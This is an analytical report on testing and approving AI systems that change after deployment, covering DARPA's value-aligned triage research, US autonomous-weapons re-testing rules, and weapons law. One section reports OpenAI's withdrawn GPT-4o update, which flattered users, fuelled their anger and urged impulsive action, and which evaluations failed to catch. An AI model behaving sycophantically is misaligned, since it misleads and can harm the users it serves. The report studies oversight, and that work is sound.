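In triage, people may disagree about what to count, not just about a single number such as a threshold. In the earlier field-hospital example, one rule favoured the casualty who was worst off and another the casualty who would gain most from surgery. A third casualty might be less badly hurt than the first and gain less than the second, but the surgeons have already postponed their operation twice. A surgeon who thinks fairness means taking turns would choose the third, while another might think fairness calls for a lottery.

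The relative weight given to two types of error does not capture all of this. To specify the surgeons' values, a developer would need to know which considerations each surgeon weighs, how heavily, and in which circumstances.

### How DARPA's programme works

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, set out to measure this. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced In the Moment (ITM), a programme for decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, argued that fixed risk values would not suit the military because combat situations and commanders' intentions change quickly.

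DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), describes two possible future uses of the technology. Soldiers with little medical training could use a triage algorithm modelled on a group of experienced medics, or the head of a combat hospital could have one tuned to their own priorities. In both cases, the algorithm would make decisions without a person approving each one.

Researchers first measure how trusted people decide, looking for "decision-maker attributes", which are stable preferences or habits such as a tolerance for risk. Each person works through invented scenarios and answers questions, called probes, in which they must choose between a few options. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes an attribute called "volume of life". A medic who scores high on it would rather treat several moderately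 injured patients than one severely injured patient if that saves more people. The answers form a profile of how often the medic made each kind of choice.

Developers then tune an algorithm to a chosen profile. The simplest way is to put the profile in a language model's instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that has injured a thief and, less severely, a person who tried to stop the theft. Without a profile, the model chose to treat the thief first. When the researchers told it to give great weight to moral desert, it chose the other person, citing that person's greater "moral merit". *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the DARPA contractor Kitware, describes another method. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic then picks the option closest to the target. The target is a number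 that an outsider can read, which helps oversight.

Next comes an alignment score, which compares the algorithm's profile with the person's. DARPA suggested a scale from 0 to 1. Cohn and colleagues based theirs on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With entropy in bits, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Suppose a medic favours saving the most lives in 80 per cent of cases, and an algorithm does so in 60 per cent. The divergence is about 0.03, so if the score is one minus the divergence, the algorithm scores 0.97. An algorithm with the opposite priorities, favouring saving the most lives in only 20 per cent of cases,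 would still score 0.72. The studies used smooth curves instead of two categories, but the example shows why a score that sounds high means little unless we know what a poor match would score.

A comparison of distributions also does not account for which cases produced them. If the medic and the algorithm each favour saving the most lives in eight cases out of ten, the algorithm gets a perfect score, even if they make their exceptions in different cases and so disagree on four of the ten. DARPA wanted an aligned algorithm to show the same attributes as the person in the same contexts, and this kind of score does not measure whether it does.

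In the last step of testing, triage professionals see the decisions of a tuned algorithm, an untuned "baseline" version and a human, without knowing which is which, and say whom they would delegate to. DARPA's preliminary goal was for them to prefer the tuned algorithm to the baseline 60 per cent of the time in Phase 1 and 85 per cent in Phase 2. DARPA also asked for a draft model for certifying triage algorithms by the end of Phase 2.

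### What Phase 1 found

Cohn and colleagues describe three Phase 1 studies. In the first, ten people, some with no medical training, answered 28 probes, and their answers fell into distinguishable clusters. The second was a dry run with 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either volume of life or "quality of life", a preference for treating patients likely to recover good function.

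For the final study, the team clarified the scenarios by adding a standard estimate of how severe each casualty's injuries were. Participants were now more willing to trust and delegate to systems that shared their profile on volume of life, but the results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. The team then developed a new way of scoring people's answers, based on how a larger group had responded to the same probes. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

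The recalculation may well be an improvement, but the team devised it after seeing the first results, so it needs confirming on new participants. The final study also collected little data on each person. Preliminary analyses had suggested that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per scenario, but the study used six.

It is easier to measure how well an algorithm follows a profile. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) built a set of triage scenarios whose answers they labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion. Ravichandran and colleagues used these scenarios to test several open models. A model that gives the same answer whether the target is high or low should score about 50 per cent. With a profile in its instructions, Llama 3.3, the largest general-purpose model they tested, averaged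 74 per cent. Kaleido, a model designed to assess values, had the highest average, 83 per cent. It scored 100 per cent on following protocol but 50 per cent on fairness, no better than if the fairness target had no effect on its answers. Newer models would probably do better, but an average score would still hide a failure on a single attribute.

### What is known of Phase 2

Phase 2 began in April 2025, according to Kitware, and DARPA had planned for it to last 18 months. The original plan was to move from small-unit triage to mass-casualty events, and from matching a group of experts to matching one person. Kitware reports that the work deals with several attributes that may conflict and now also covers cybersecurity, where a defender may have to choose between keeping data secret and keeping a service running.

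*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team, reports results from 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The paper does not name the phase, but the study is probably from Phase 2, because it measured different attributes from the earlier studies. These were how far people favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, how far they favour their own unit, how much they protect themselves, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have. Participants chose the tuned algorithm over the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices, which matches DARPA's goal for Phase 2.

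That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the evaluators tuned the algorithm to resemble each participant and then asked about situations chosen to bring out the attributes in question. Participants who preferred it were largely preferring their own answers. The alignment score was only weakly correlated with trust (about 0.22), accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

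British forces ran similar trials in October 2025. Medics reviewed the decisions of a simulated lead medic, whose priorities either matched or clashed with theirs, and learned only afterwards that the lead medic was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 news story from Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, describes the trials but gives no results.

### The argument against specifying values in advance

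DARPA started from the view that difficult decisions have no right answer. Someone who accepts this might conclude that a change plan can never cover a change in values. The argument would run as follows:

1. A change plan needs criteria, fixed in advance, for telling a successful change from an unsuccessful one.
2. Contested decisions have no agreed right answer.
3. Without an agreed right answer, no test can show that a change in values is acceptable.

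Conclusion: a change plan cannot cover a change in values.

A plan needs criteria because, without them, a reviewer would have to decide whether each change was good enough. A regulator could instead approve a procedure for making changes, as happens under the UN rules for vehicle software, but someone following that procedure would still have to make that decision.

Many cases have an agreed right answer even when the type of decision is contested, though some do not. Nearly every medic would treat a bleeding artery before a sprained ankle. Nearly everyone would also reject a system whose ranking changed when a casualty's name did, or one that picked a treatment giving every patient a lower chance of survival. Some disagreements are about facts, such as how badly a casualty is injured, and better information can settle them. Tests can therefore rule out many unacceptable systems. But competing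 values mostly lead to the same answer in these cases. If two rules for ranking casualties give the same answer in 70 scenarios out of 100, a test on those 70 can't show whether to switch rules, because the switch affects only the other 30.

Even afterwards, results do not always show whether a decision was right. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, makes this point about AI that helps with military planning, where a failed plan may still have been the best one available. Likewise, a casualty's death after surgery does not show that the surgeon should have operated on someone else.

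DARPA borrowed its answer from medical imaging. Radiologists may disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the range of outlines drawn by experts. Those outlines are all estimates of one real boundary, but two surgeons who would operate on different casualties are not estimating the same thing, and there may be no sensible option halfway between their choices.

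The range also depends on whom the researchers ask. A pool of medics leaves out patients, and a small pool can miss less common views. DARPA expected its evaluators to supply about three to five trusted people. If one surgeon in five holds a particular view, a random pool of four surgeons has a 41 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it.

The third premise is the weakest, because "acceptable" can mean either that the system does what its owners say it does or that what they chose was right. A test can check only the first. But regulators already approve devices without a test of the second. No experiment could prove that the 3-point margin in the intensive-care example was right, for instance. If the argument ruled out every change that rests on a value judgement, it would rule out non-inferiority margins too.

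The argument does show, more narrowly, that passing a test cannot by itself justify a change in values, because someone has to choose the values first. Few people object to letting a company and a regulator choose a small margin for an intensive-care alarm. The order in which an army treats the wounded is much more disputed, so it matters more who chooses it and on whose behalf.

### Testing fidelity to a declared profile

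This suggests a division of labour in which an accountable authority declares the profile and a test checks whether the system follows it. Michael Santoro, a management scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, makes a similar case about targeting. Any system has to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and Santoro argues that military doctrine and rules of engagement should settle that balance beforehand, because an operator under fire cannot settle it consistently.

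Researchers have begun to build suitable tests. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a "steerable benchmark", a set of scenarios in which each possible response is labelled with the values it expresses. Testers set a target profile of values, check whether the system picks the matching response, then change the target and test again.

The most important test scenarios are those where the old and new profiles call for different choices. Suppose the profiles differ in 100 of a test's 400 scenarios. A system that still followed the old profile could match the new one in the other 300 and score 75 per cent. Testers should therefore report the two groups separately, using the 100 to check whether the values changed as intended and the 300 to check whether anything else changed by accident.

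Even this test takes some judgement, because someone has to decide which response a profile calls for. An instruction to be fair could mean holding a lottery, taking turns or ignoring which side a casualty fought on. In DARPA's Phase 1, the results for quality of life depended on how the researchers scored people's answers. If an authority declared only that a system should value fairness, whoever wrote the labels would decide what fairness meant. The authority would do better to publish worked examples, including hard ones, along with the general principle.

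#### Whether profiles carry over to new situations

A system may follow its profile in every test scenario but depart from it in a situation the tests did not cover. Hu and colleagues designed their scenarios to test one attribute at a time, but a real casualty may at once be badly hurt, unlikely to survive, and a member of the medic's own unit. Four attributes with five levels each make 625 profiles, and a system could behave differently under each profile in each kind of situation.

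Some evidence suggests that profiles carry over to other settings. McVay and colleagues report that people's answers to the attribute questions predicted what they did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first. They also found that tuned algorithms matched real participants better than the baseline did on all four attributes together. But virtual reality is a simulation, and medics who have gone two days without sleep may not act on the priorities they expressed in a quiet room.

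It is also hard to define a failure to carry over. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who first treats the patients most likely to survive and, after saving enough of them, turns to the most critical. They regard this as one stable value expressed in two circumstances. They may be right, but such a flexible explanation could fit almost any behaviour. For a fair test, the authority would have to write down beforehand when the medic, or the algorithm, should switch.

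The sensible response is to limit reliance on a profile. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a decision to delegate should take account of how well a system's values match those of whoever is delegating, how accurate its beliefs are and which actions are open to it. Trusting a system with whatever problem it might face would require nearly perfect alignment and complete confidence in its beliefs, which the paper notes are rare in practice. A test of fidelity is therefore most convincing when it covers a narrow range of situations and the system is confined to that range.

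#### Why willingness to delegate is a poor test of values

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Measuring this is reasonable if the concern is that soldiers will refuse to use a useful tool. But such trust is weak evidence that the tool's values are right, because people tend to trust those who agree with them.

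Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, showed this with 263 civilians. When the AI made the same triage choice as a participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high as when it did not. The participants had no medical or triage training with which to judge the AI's decisions, so their trust is little evidence of whether those decisions were good. Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI, which suggests that the explanations reinforced trust more than they created it.

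A medic with bad priorities would presumably also prefer an algorithm that shared them. Cohn and colleagues warn that a system tuned to someone who cares strongly about quality of life might give less priority to patients with severe disabilities. If each medic had a personal version, a patient's priority could depend on who was on duty. The researchers conclude that official standards should limit how far a system adapts to an individual. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine which wounded soldiers are treated first, so an algorithm that accurately copied a medic's preference for his or her own unit could break the law.

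Delegation studies are also limited because researchers ask medics whether they would delegate a decision to an algorithm, but do not ask casualties whether they would delegate to the same one. Casualties bear most of the consequences of the decision.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Values can also change without anyone deciding to change them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April and acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for people's mental health.

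Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test, in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. Both gave positive results. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that they had been told to concentrate on tone and style, with no explicit instruction to look for sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the good results from users.

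OpenAI later said that its evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy, and that its A/B tests had lacked the signals to show it. It also admitted that it should have paid more attention to the doubts of the testers, who had noticed something the measurements had not shown.

The A/B test had the same weakness as a delegation study. It measured whether people liked the model's answers, and a model that flatters people is likely to score well on that. Testing on more users would not have helped, because they would have liked the flattery too.

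The episode gives only limited support to the view that values cannot be specified in advance. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy, but the company had no adequate test of whether the update met that requirement. With such a test, it might have caught the problem before release. Changes in behaviour that nobody has thought to rule out are harder to catch, and the testers' vague unease may be the only warning. A release procedure could let testers delay an update on that basis, even if it passes every scored test.

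OpenAI was also well placed to discover and undo its mistake. It controlled the model centrally and still had the earlier version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and users soon complained about the new behaviour. A triage algorithm in a small military unit might rank only a few dozen casualties a month, and those it wrongly put last would be the least able to complain.

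## How defence approves systems that change

Directive 3000.09 contains the US military's main rules for weapons that can choose their own targets. The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in 2023. Like device law, the directive combines a review before use with rules about later changes. But FDA reviews products that other organisations make and use, while the Pentagon reviews weapons for its own forces. Unlike a hospital, the Pentagon also faces enemies who will study a weapon and look for ways to fool it, which gives it a reason to want frequent changes.

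### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. They check, among other things, that there are plans for realistic tests and that the design will allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person has to approve each attack. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman carry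 out a second review, which covers the test results, the training and the legal review.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
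- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against equipment

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision would therefore not need the three officials' approval, though it would still need testing and a legal review. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided or manually guided munitions, or systems that are not weapons.

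The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version dropped that exclusion, but a separate clause still requires legal reviews.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. There is no public list of approved autonomous weapons like the one FDA keeps for AI devices.

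### What the military must test again

Before a weapon enters service, it goes through an initial operational test, a trial under realistic conditions. The directive's rules on re-testing apply to changes made after that trial. The two versions differ as follows:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Any later change | Testing to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse | The same aim, with "appropriate" testing and data collection as the Pentagon's director of operational testing directs |
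| Software | A regression test, automated where feasible | The best available methods, including simulation where feasible |
| New or revised operating states | Tests of each one | Tests tailored to each one, as the director directs |
| Changes in surroundings | No specific duty to monitor | Monitoring for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more tests |
| Modified version of an approved weapon | No specific rule on repeating the senior review | A new senior review if the version falls outside what officials approved |

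A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The 2012 version explicitly required one, while the 2023 version leaves the method open and gives the director more discretion. This could lead to better tests, since a fixed set of old cases may miss new faults, but it also makes the rule depend more on one office.

An operating state describes the system's status, which for the ship's gun might be searching, tracking or firing. If engineers add a mode in which the gun fires without waiting for a sailor's confirmation, they must test that mode. They may also have to repeat the trial of the whole system, because the gun now has a new way to go from tracking to firing.

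This approach suits software with a known list of modes better than it suits machine learning. Retraining the gun's classifier could change which aircraft the gun fires at without changing the three states or the permitted moves between them. The rule about "any further changes" is broad enough to cover a retrained model, but neither version's re-testing rules mention machine learning or explain how to treat a weapon that adjusts itself in use. Counting every adjustment as a change would make testing endless, while counting none would soon leave the weapon running a version that had not been tested.

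The 2023 version does more to address drift. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, its input data and how troops use it. US law has no equivalent requirement for most AI medical devices. Slow updating is also a danger, so the directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data. If an enemy discovered that a certain paint pattern made its trucks look like ambulances to the classifier, a month's delay in correcting the model could lead to deaths.

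The directive has no equivalent of a change plan, and the nearest thing is the scope of the original approval. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" enough from those approved to fall outside that scope. This gives some protection against bio-creep, because the comparison is with the approved weapon rather than the previous version. But someone has to keep track of how small changes add up, and the directive sets no threshold for "substantially". The military department that owns the weapon decides whether to submit a modified weapon for review, although it can ask a Pentagon working group for advice.

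Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the text was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light. Both descriptions fit, because the text clarifies the procedure without ruling out any type of weapon.

### Whether anyone checks the tests

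Since 2023, much of the re-testing has depended on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently judges whether new weapons work. After a May 2025 memorandum from the defense secretary, the office cut many civilian posts, including those of staff who assess individual programmes. GAO auditors warned that it would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the staff shortage continued.

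Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports a related GAO finding that in February 2026 the independent office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on a fast-track route for buying weapons. That was after the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. The directive's testing rules apply whichever route a programme takes and whether or not it is on the list. An autonomous weapon on the fast track therefore still needs testing after a change, but the office may never examine the results.

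### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have issued one without releasing it. Outsiders therefore have only the 2023 text, with no newer re-testing rules to compare it with.

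The memorandum gives only general instructions for the update, which must account for the rapid progress of AI and respect the chain of command. It does not specify whether every change will still need testing, or whether the director of operational testing will keep the power to decide how much testing is needed. Annual review would be a large change for a directive whose first two versions were more than ten years apart.

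The memorandum is more specific about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement directly addresses the problem of foundation models that change without the device maker's knowledge, which FDA has so far only asked about. But an official can approve a change without testing it, so the rule protects troops only if the change is also tested. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for keeping high-security systems reliable once they are in use.

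Commentators disagree about the memorandum's likely effect. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes its order to update military AI policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum is meant to manage the government's dependence on technology it did not design and cannot replicate. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

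Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth because he was concerned that a rapid update could put US troops, allies and partners at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A badly tested weapon can endanger US troops by attacking its own side.

The best argument for approving systems quickly is that delay also harms people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that Russia is already using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement, and argues that the United States can't learn as quickly by deliberating. This supports faster testing and experiments in exercises, which CSIS recommends, more strongly than it supports less testing, because an armed force learns little from an engagement if nobody has measured how the weapon behaves. CSIS also recommends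 systematically evaluating each system's failures and risks as its autonomy expands.

### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 pushes towards more frequent changes. According to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, its demands include seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and "30-day AI Model Parity", which aims to give the department the newest models within 30 days of their public release. In September, the Pentagon added procedures for AI-assisted software development (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

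The directive's testing rules still apply under the 30-day target. Many of the models will never be part of a weapon, but the target would be hard to meet for one that was. Suppose testers want to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon with a new model would hit an unintended target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. They would need about 3,000 trials without such an error, or 100 a day for 30 days. They could easily run that many in a simulator but hardly on a firing range, and a simulator tests only the enemy tactics that its designers thought of.

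The strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "Responsible AI", its term for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that the term now includes using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

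There is a reasonable argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces use their tools, but a product without a narrow purpose is harder to test. FDA can judge a device because its maker states an intended use. Similarly, the 2023 directive says that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and that the Pentagon should test it within those uses throughout its life. Permission for "any lawful use" does not specify which uses to test, so the Pentagon would have to define each one itself.

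Project teams may not be ready to do this work. GAO surveyed ten officials, each building a different military AI weapon or tool. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had reported by February. The division that supports these teams had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment".

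The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply uncrewed systems quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command could make updates easier to track if it put scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, but its stated mission emphasises speed, scale and cost.

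### What Congress may add

Congress could put some of these rules into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate's version includes rules on AI and autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that one provision, from Senator Mark Kelly, is meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force.

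The bill's text was not yet final in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards. The two chambers often change or drop provisions as they agree on a single text, and the bill usually becomes law in December.

A statute would be harder to weaken than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive on its own. But a law that kept people responsible for lethal force would not by itself determine how much testing an update needs. A commander could accept full responsibility for a weapon without knowing that a recent update had made it worse at recognising ambulances.

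### When an update makes a new weapon

International law also requires most states to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds more than 170 states, including China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Pakistan are also outside it. Some lawyers argue that every state has a similar duty anyway, because no state can obey the law of war without checking its weapons.

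The article does not prescribe a method of review, require states to publish the results, or define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, holds that a significant modification to an existing weapon also calls for a review. That is fairly easy to apply to a missile with a larger warhead, but lawyers disagree about how it applies to software that learns.

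On a narrow view, an update creates a new weapon only if it changes the weapon's purpose or the kind of damage it does. On a broader view, a change in how the weapon picks targets can be enough. With a rifle, lawyers review the weapon and the soldier is responsible for aiming it lawfully. An autonomous weapon's software does part of the aiming, so retraining can affect whether the weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

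Suppose testers show an anti-tank drone 100 tanks and 900 civilian vehicles. The current version attacks 80 of the tanks and 2 of the civilian vehicles, and an updated version attacks 95 tanks and 11 civilian vehicles. The warhead and purpose have not changed, so the updated drone is the same weapon on the narrow view, but on the broader view it needs a new review because it attacks more than five times as many civilian vehicles. Lawyers could not settle the matter by looking up a permitted error rate, because the law of war sets no numerical limit. It prohibits attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

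The broader view seems better for autonomous weapons because it follows the behaviour that the law is meant to control, but it would require many reviews. A force that retrained 50 types of drone every month would need 600 a year, and its lawyers might then do little more than sign forms. A weapon that learned during a battle would be even harder to review, because lawyers cannot examine behaviour that does not exist yet. They could require engineers to lock the software after the review, or they could review limits on what the weapon may learn, if testers can show that it stays within them.

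The treaty does not bind the United States, but the US rule is clearer on this point. The 2023 directive requires a legal review of an intended "modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The matching clause in the 2012 version required legal reviews but did not mention modifications. Neither version specifies how large a change must be to require a review.

### Software that recommends targets

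A decision-support system can influence who lives and dies without firing a weapon. Maven, a US military AI project that began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in images and video. CSIS describes the Maven Smart System as software for intelligence and targeting, and reports that the Pentagon made it a formal programme in March 2026.

It is unclear how the directive applies to such software. If the software is part of a weapon system and highlights possible targets for an operator to choose from, the weapon is semi-autonomous, so it must be tested but does not need approval from the three senior officials. If the software runs on a computer at headquarters and sends a list of targets to several units, the Pentagon could decide that it is not a weapon system. The 2023 version explicitly excludes systems that are not weapons, which the 2012 list of exclusions did not mention.

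The effect on civilians could be the same in either case. Suppose the software proposes 200 targets a day, of which 10 are mistakes, and officers catch 5 of them. An update doubles the output to 400 targets with the same accuracy, so 20 are now mistakes. The officers have half as much time for each target and catch only 5 of the 20. Wrongful attacks rise from 5 a day to 15, although the software is as accurate as before and a person still approves every attack. To find this problem, testers would have to study the officers and the software together.

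CSIS proposes extending the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. This would close part of the gap, but it would not cover the example above, because an officer formally decides each time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. A new definition may matter less than a rule requiring testing after changes to any software that substantially influences an attack, whatever its legal category.

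Article 36 might cover more than the directive, since it applies to "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. Some lawyers think targeting software qualifies, but states that disagree can leave it out of their reviews. The EU AI Act does not fill this gap, because it excludes purely military systems. Software that ranks targets for an air force will therefore be exempt from the Act's strictest rules, which will apply to programs that rank applicants for rent support.

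### APPRAISE-HRI under two sets of rules

Medical software for soldiers can fall under device law and outside the weapons rules. US Army researchers developed APPRAISE-HRI, a triage aid that uses heart rate and blood pressure to rate each casualty's risk of haemorrhage as low, average or high. It is meant to help because internal bleeding is easy to miss.

FDA cleared APPRAISE-HRI as a medical device after reviewing whether it was safe and effective enough for its intended use, estimating the risk of haemorrhage. Later changes to the model fall under the ordinary device rules, which give an army medic some of the same protection as a civilian paramedic, and the same weaknesses. For example, accuracy among civilians may not carry over to a battlefield, because soldiers may be younger and fitter than most trauma patients and more likely to have blast injuries.

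APPRAISE-HRI is not a weapon, so the directive did not call for a review by the officials who approve autonomous weapons. Nor would the software normally need a legal review under Article 36. Military authorities still have to decide whether the software is useful, which units should carry it and how to train medics, but the directive's rules on realistic testing and re-testing do not apply to those decisions.

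FDA's clearance also does not settle what a medic should do with the result. Suppose two casualties are at high risk, five are at average risk, and a helicopter has room for five. A medic might send both high-risk casualties first. If the nearest surgeon were many hours away and neither high-risk casualty was likely to survive the flight, the medic might give all five places to those at average risk. The Army could change its guidance from the first choice to the second without altering the software, and FDA would have no update to review.

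If software ranked the casualties itself, as the algorithms in DARPA's In the Moment programme do, the choice between those rules would be built into the product. FDA might then have to review that choice as part of a device, with no agreed right answer to test it against. Directive 3000.09 would still not apply, because the software would be unarmed.

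## Which mechanisms would work in defence

APPRAISE-HRI, the Army's triage aid for internal bleeding, went through ordinary FDA review. That was possible because the Army could say exactly what the app was for and check its answers against hospital records. Neither is possible for many military systems, so we should ask what the medical mechanisms need to work.

### What the medical rules depend on

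Change plans, monitoring and recall rely on six conditions:

- The system has a stable intended use.
- Someone can eventually check whether its outputs were right.
- An independent authority can refuse to authorise it.
- Users and outsiders can report errors.
- Its surroundings do not adapt to defeat it.
- There is time to stop it before a fault does much more harm.

Even in medicine, these conditions are only partly met. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, rates the FDA's power to correct devices as strong, but its monitoring after authorisation as weaker than its review beforehand. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that a device with a change plan may adapt only while it stays safe and effective for the "expected conditions of use", whereas in war the enemy tries to create conditions that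 were not expected.

The table applies the conditions to a triage aid, software that recognises targets in drone video, and a language model that advises military planners. The ratings are inferences from the evidence below, not a published standard.

| Condition | Triage aid | Target recognition | Planning adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable intended use | Yes, if it only estimates a medical risk | Only for listed targets in a known region | No, unless someone limits it to narrow tasks |
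| Checkable outcomes | Mostly, from medical records | Sometimes, after a strike | Rarely |
| Independent authority | FDA | Officials inside the Pentagon | No clear one |
| Reports of errors | Medics can report, but some casualties die first | Operators can report, but people harmed mostly can't | Planners can report only what they notice |
| Surroundings that do not adapt | Mostly | No | No |
| Time to stop | Usually | Sometimes only seconds | Usually, if anyone sees the need |

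The triage aid, APPRAISE-HRI, comes closest to an ordinary medical device. FDA's clearance summary, reproduced by Innolitics, limits it to screening US service members for risk of haemorrhage and states that it is not meant to diagnose or direct treatment. According to Lagasse (2024), in *Vital Signs*, an Army magazine article, FDA sent the developers 26 questions before they applied and raised the need to validate the app on data they had never used.

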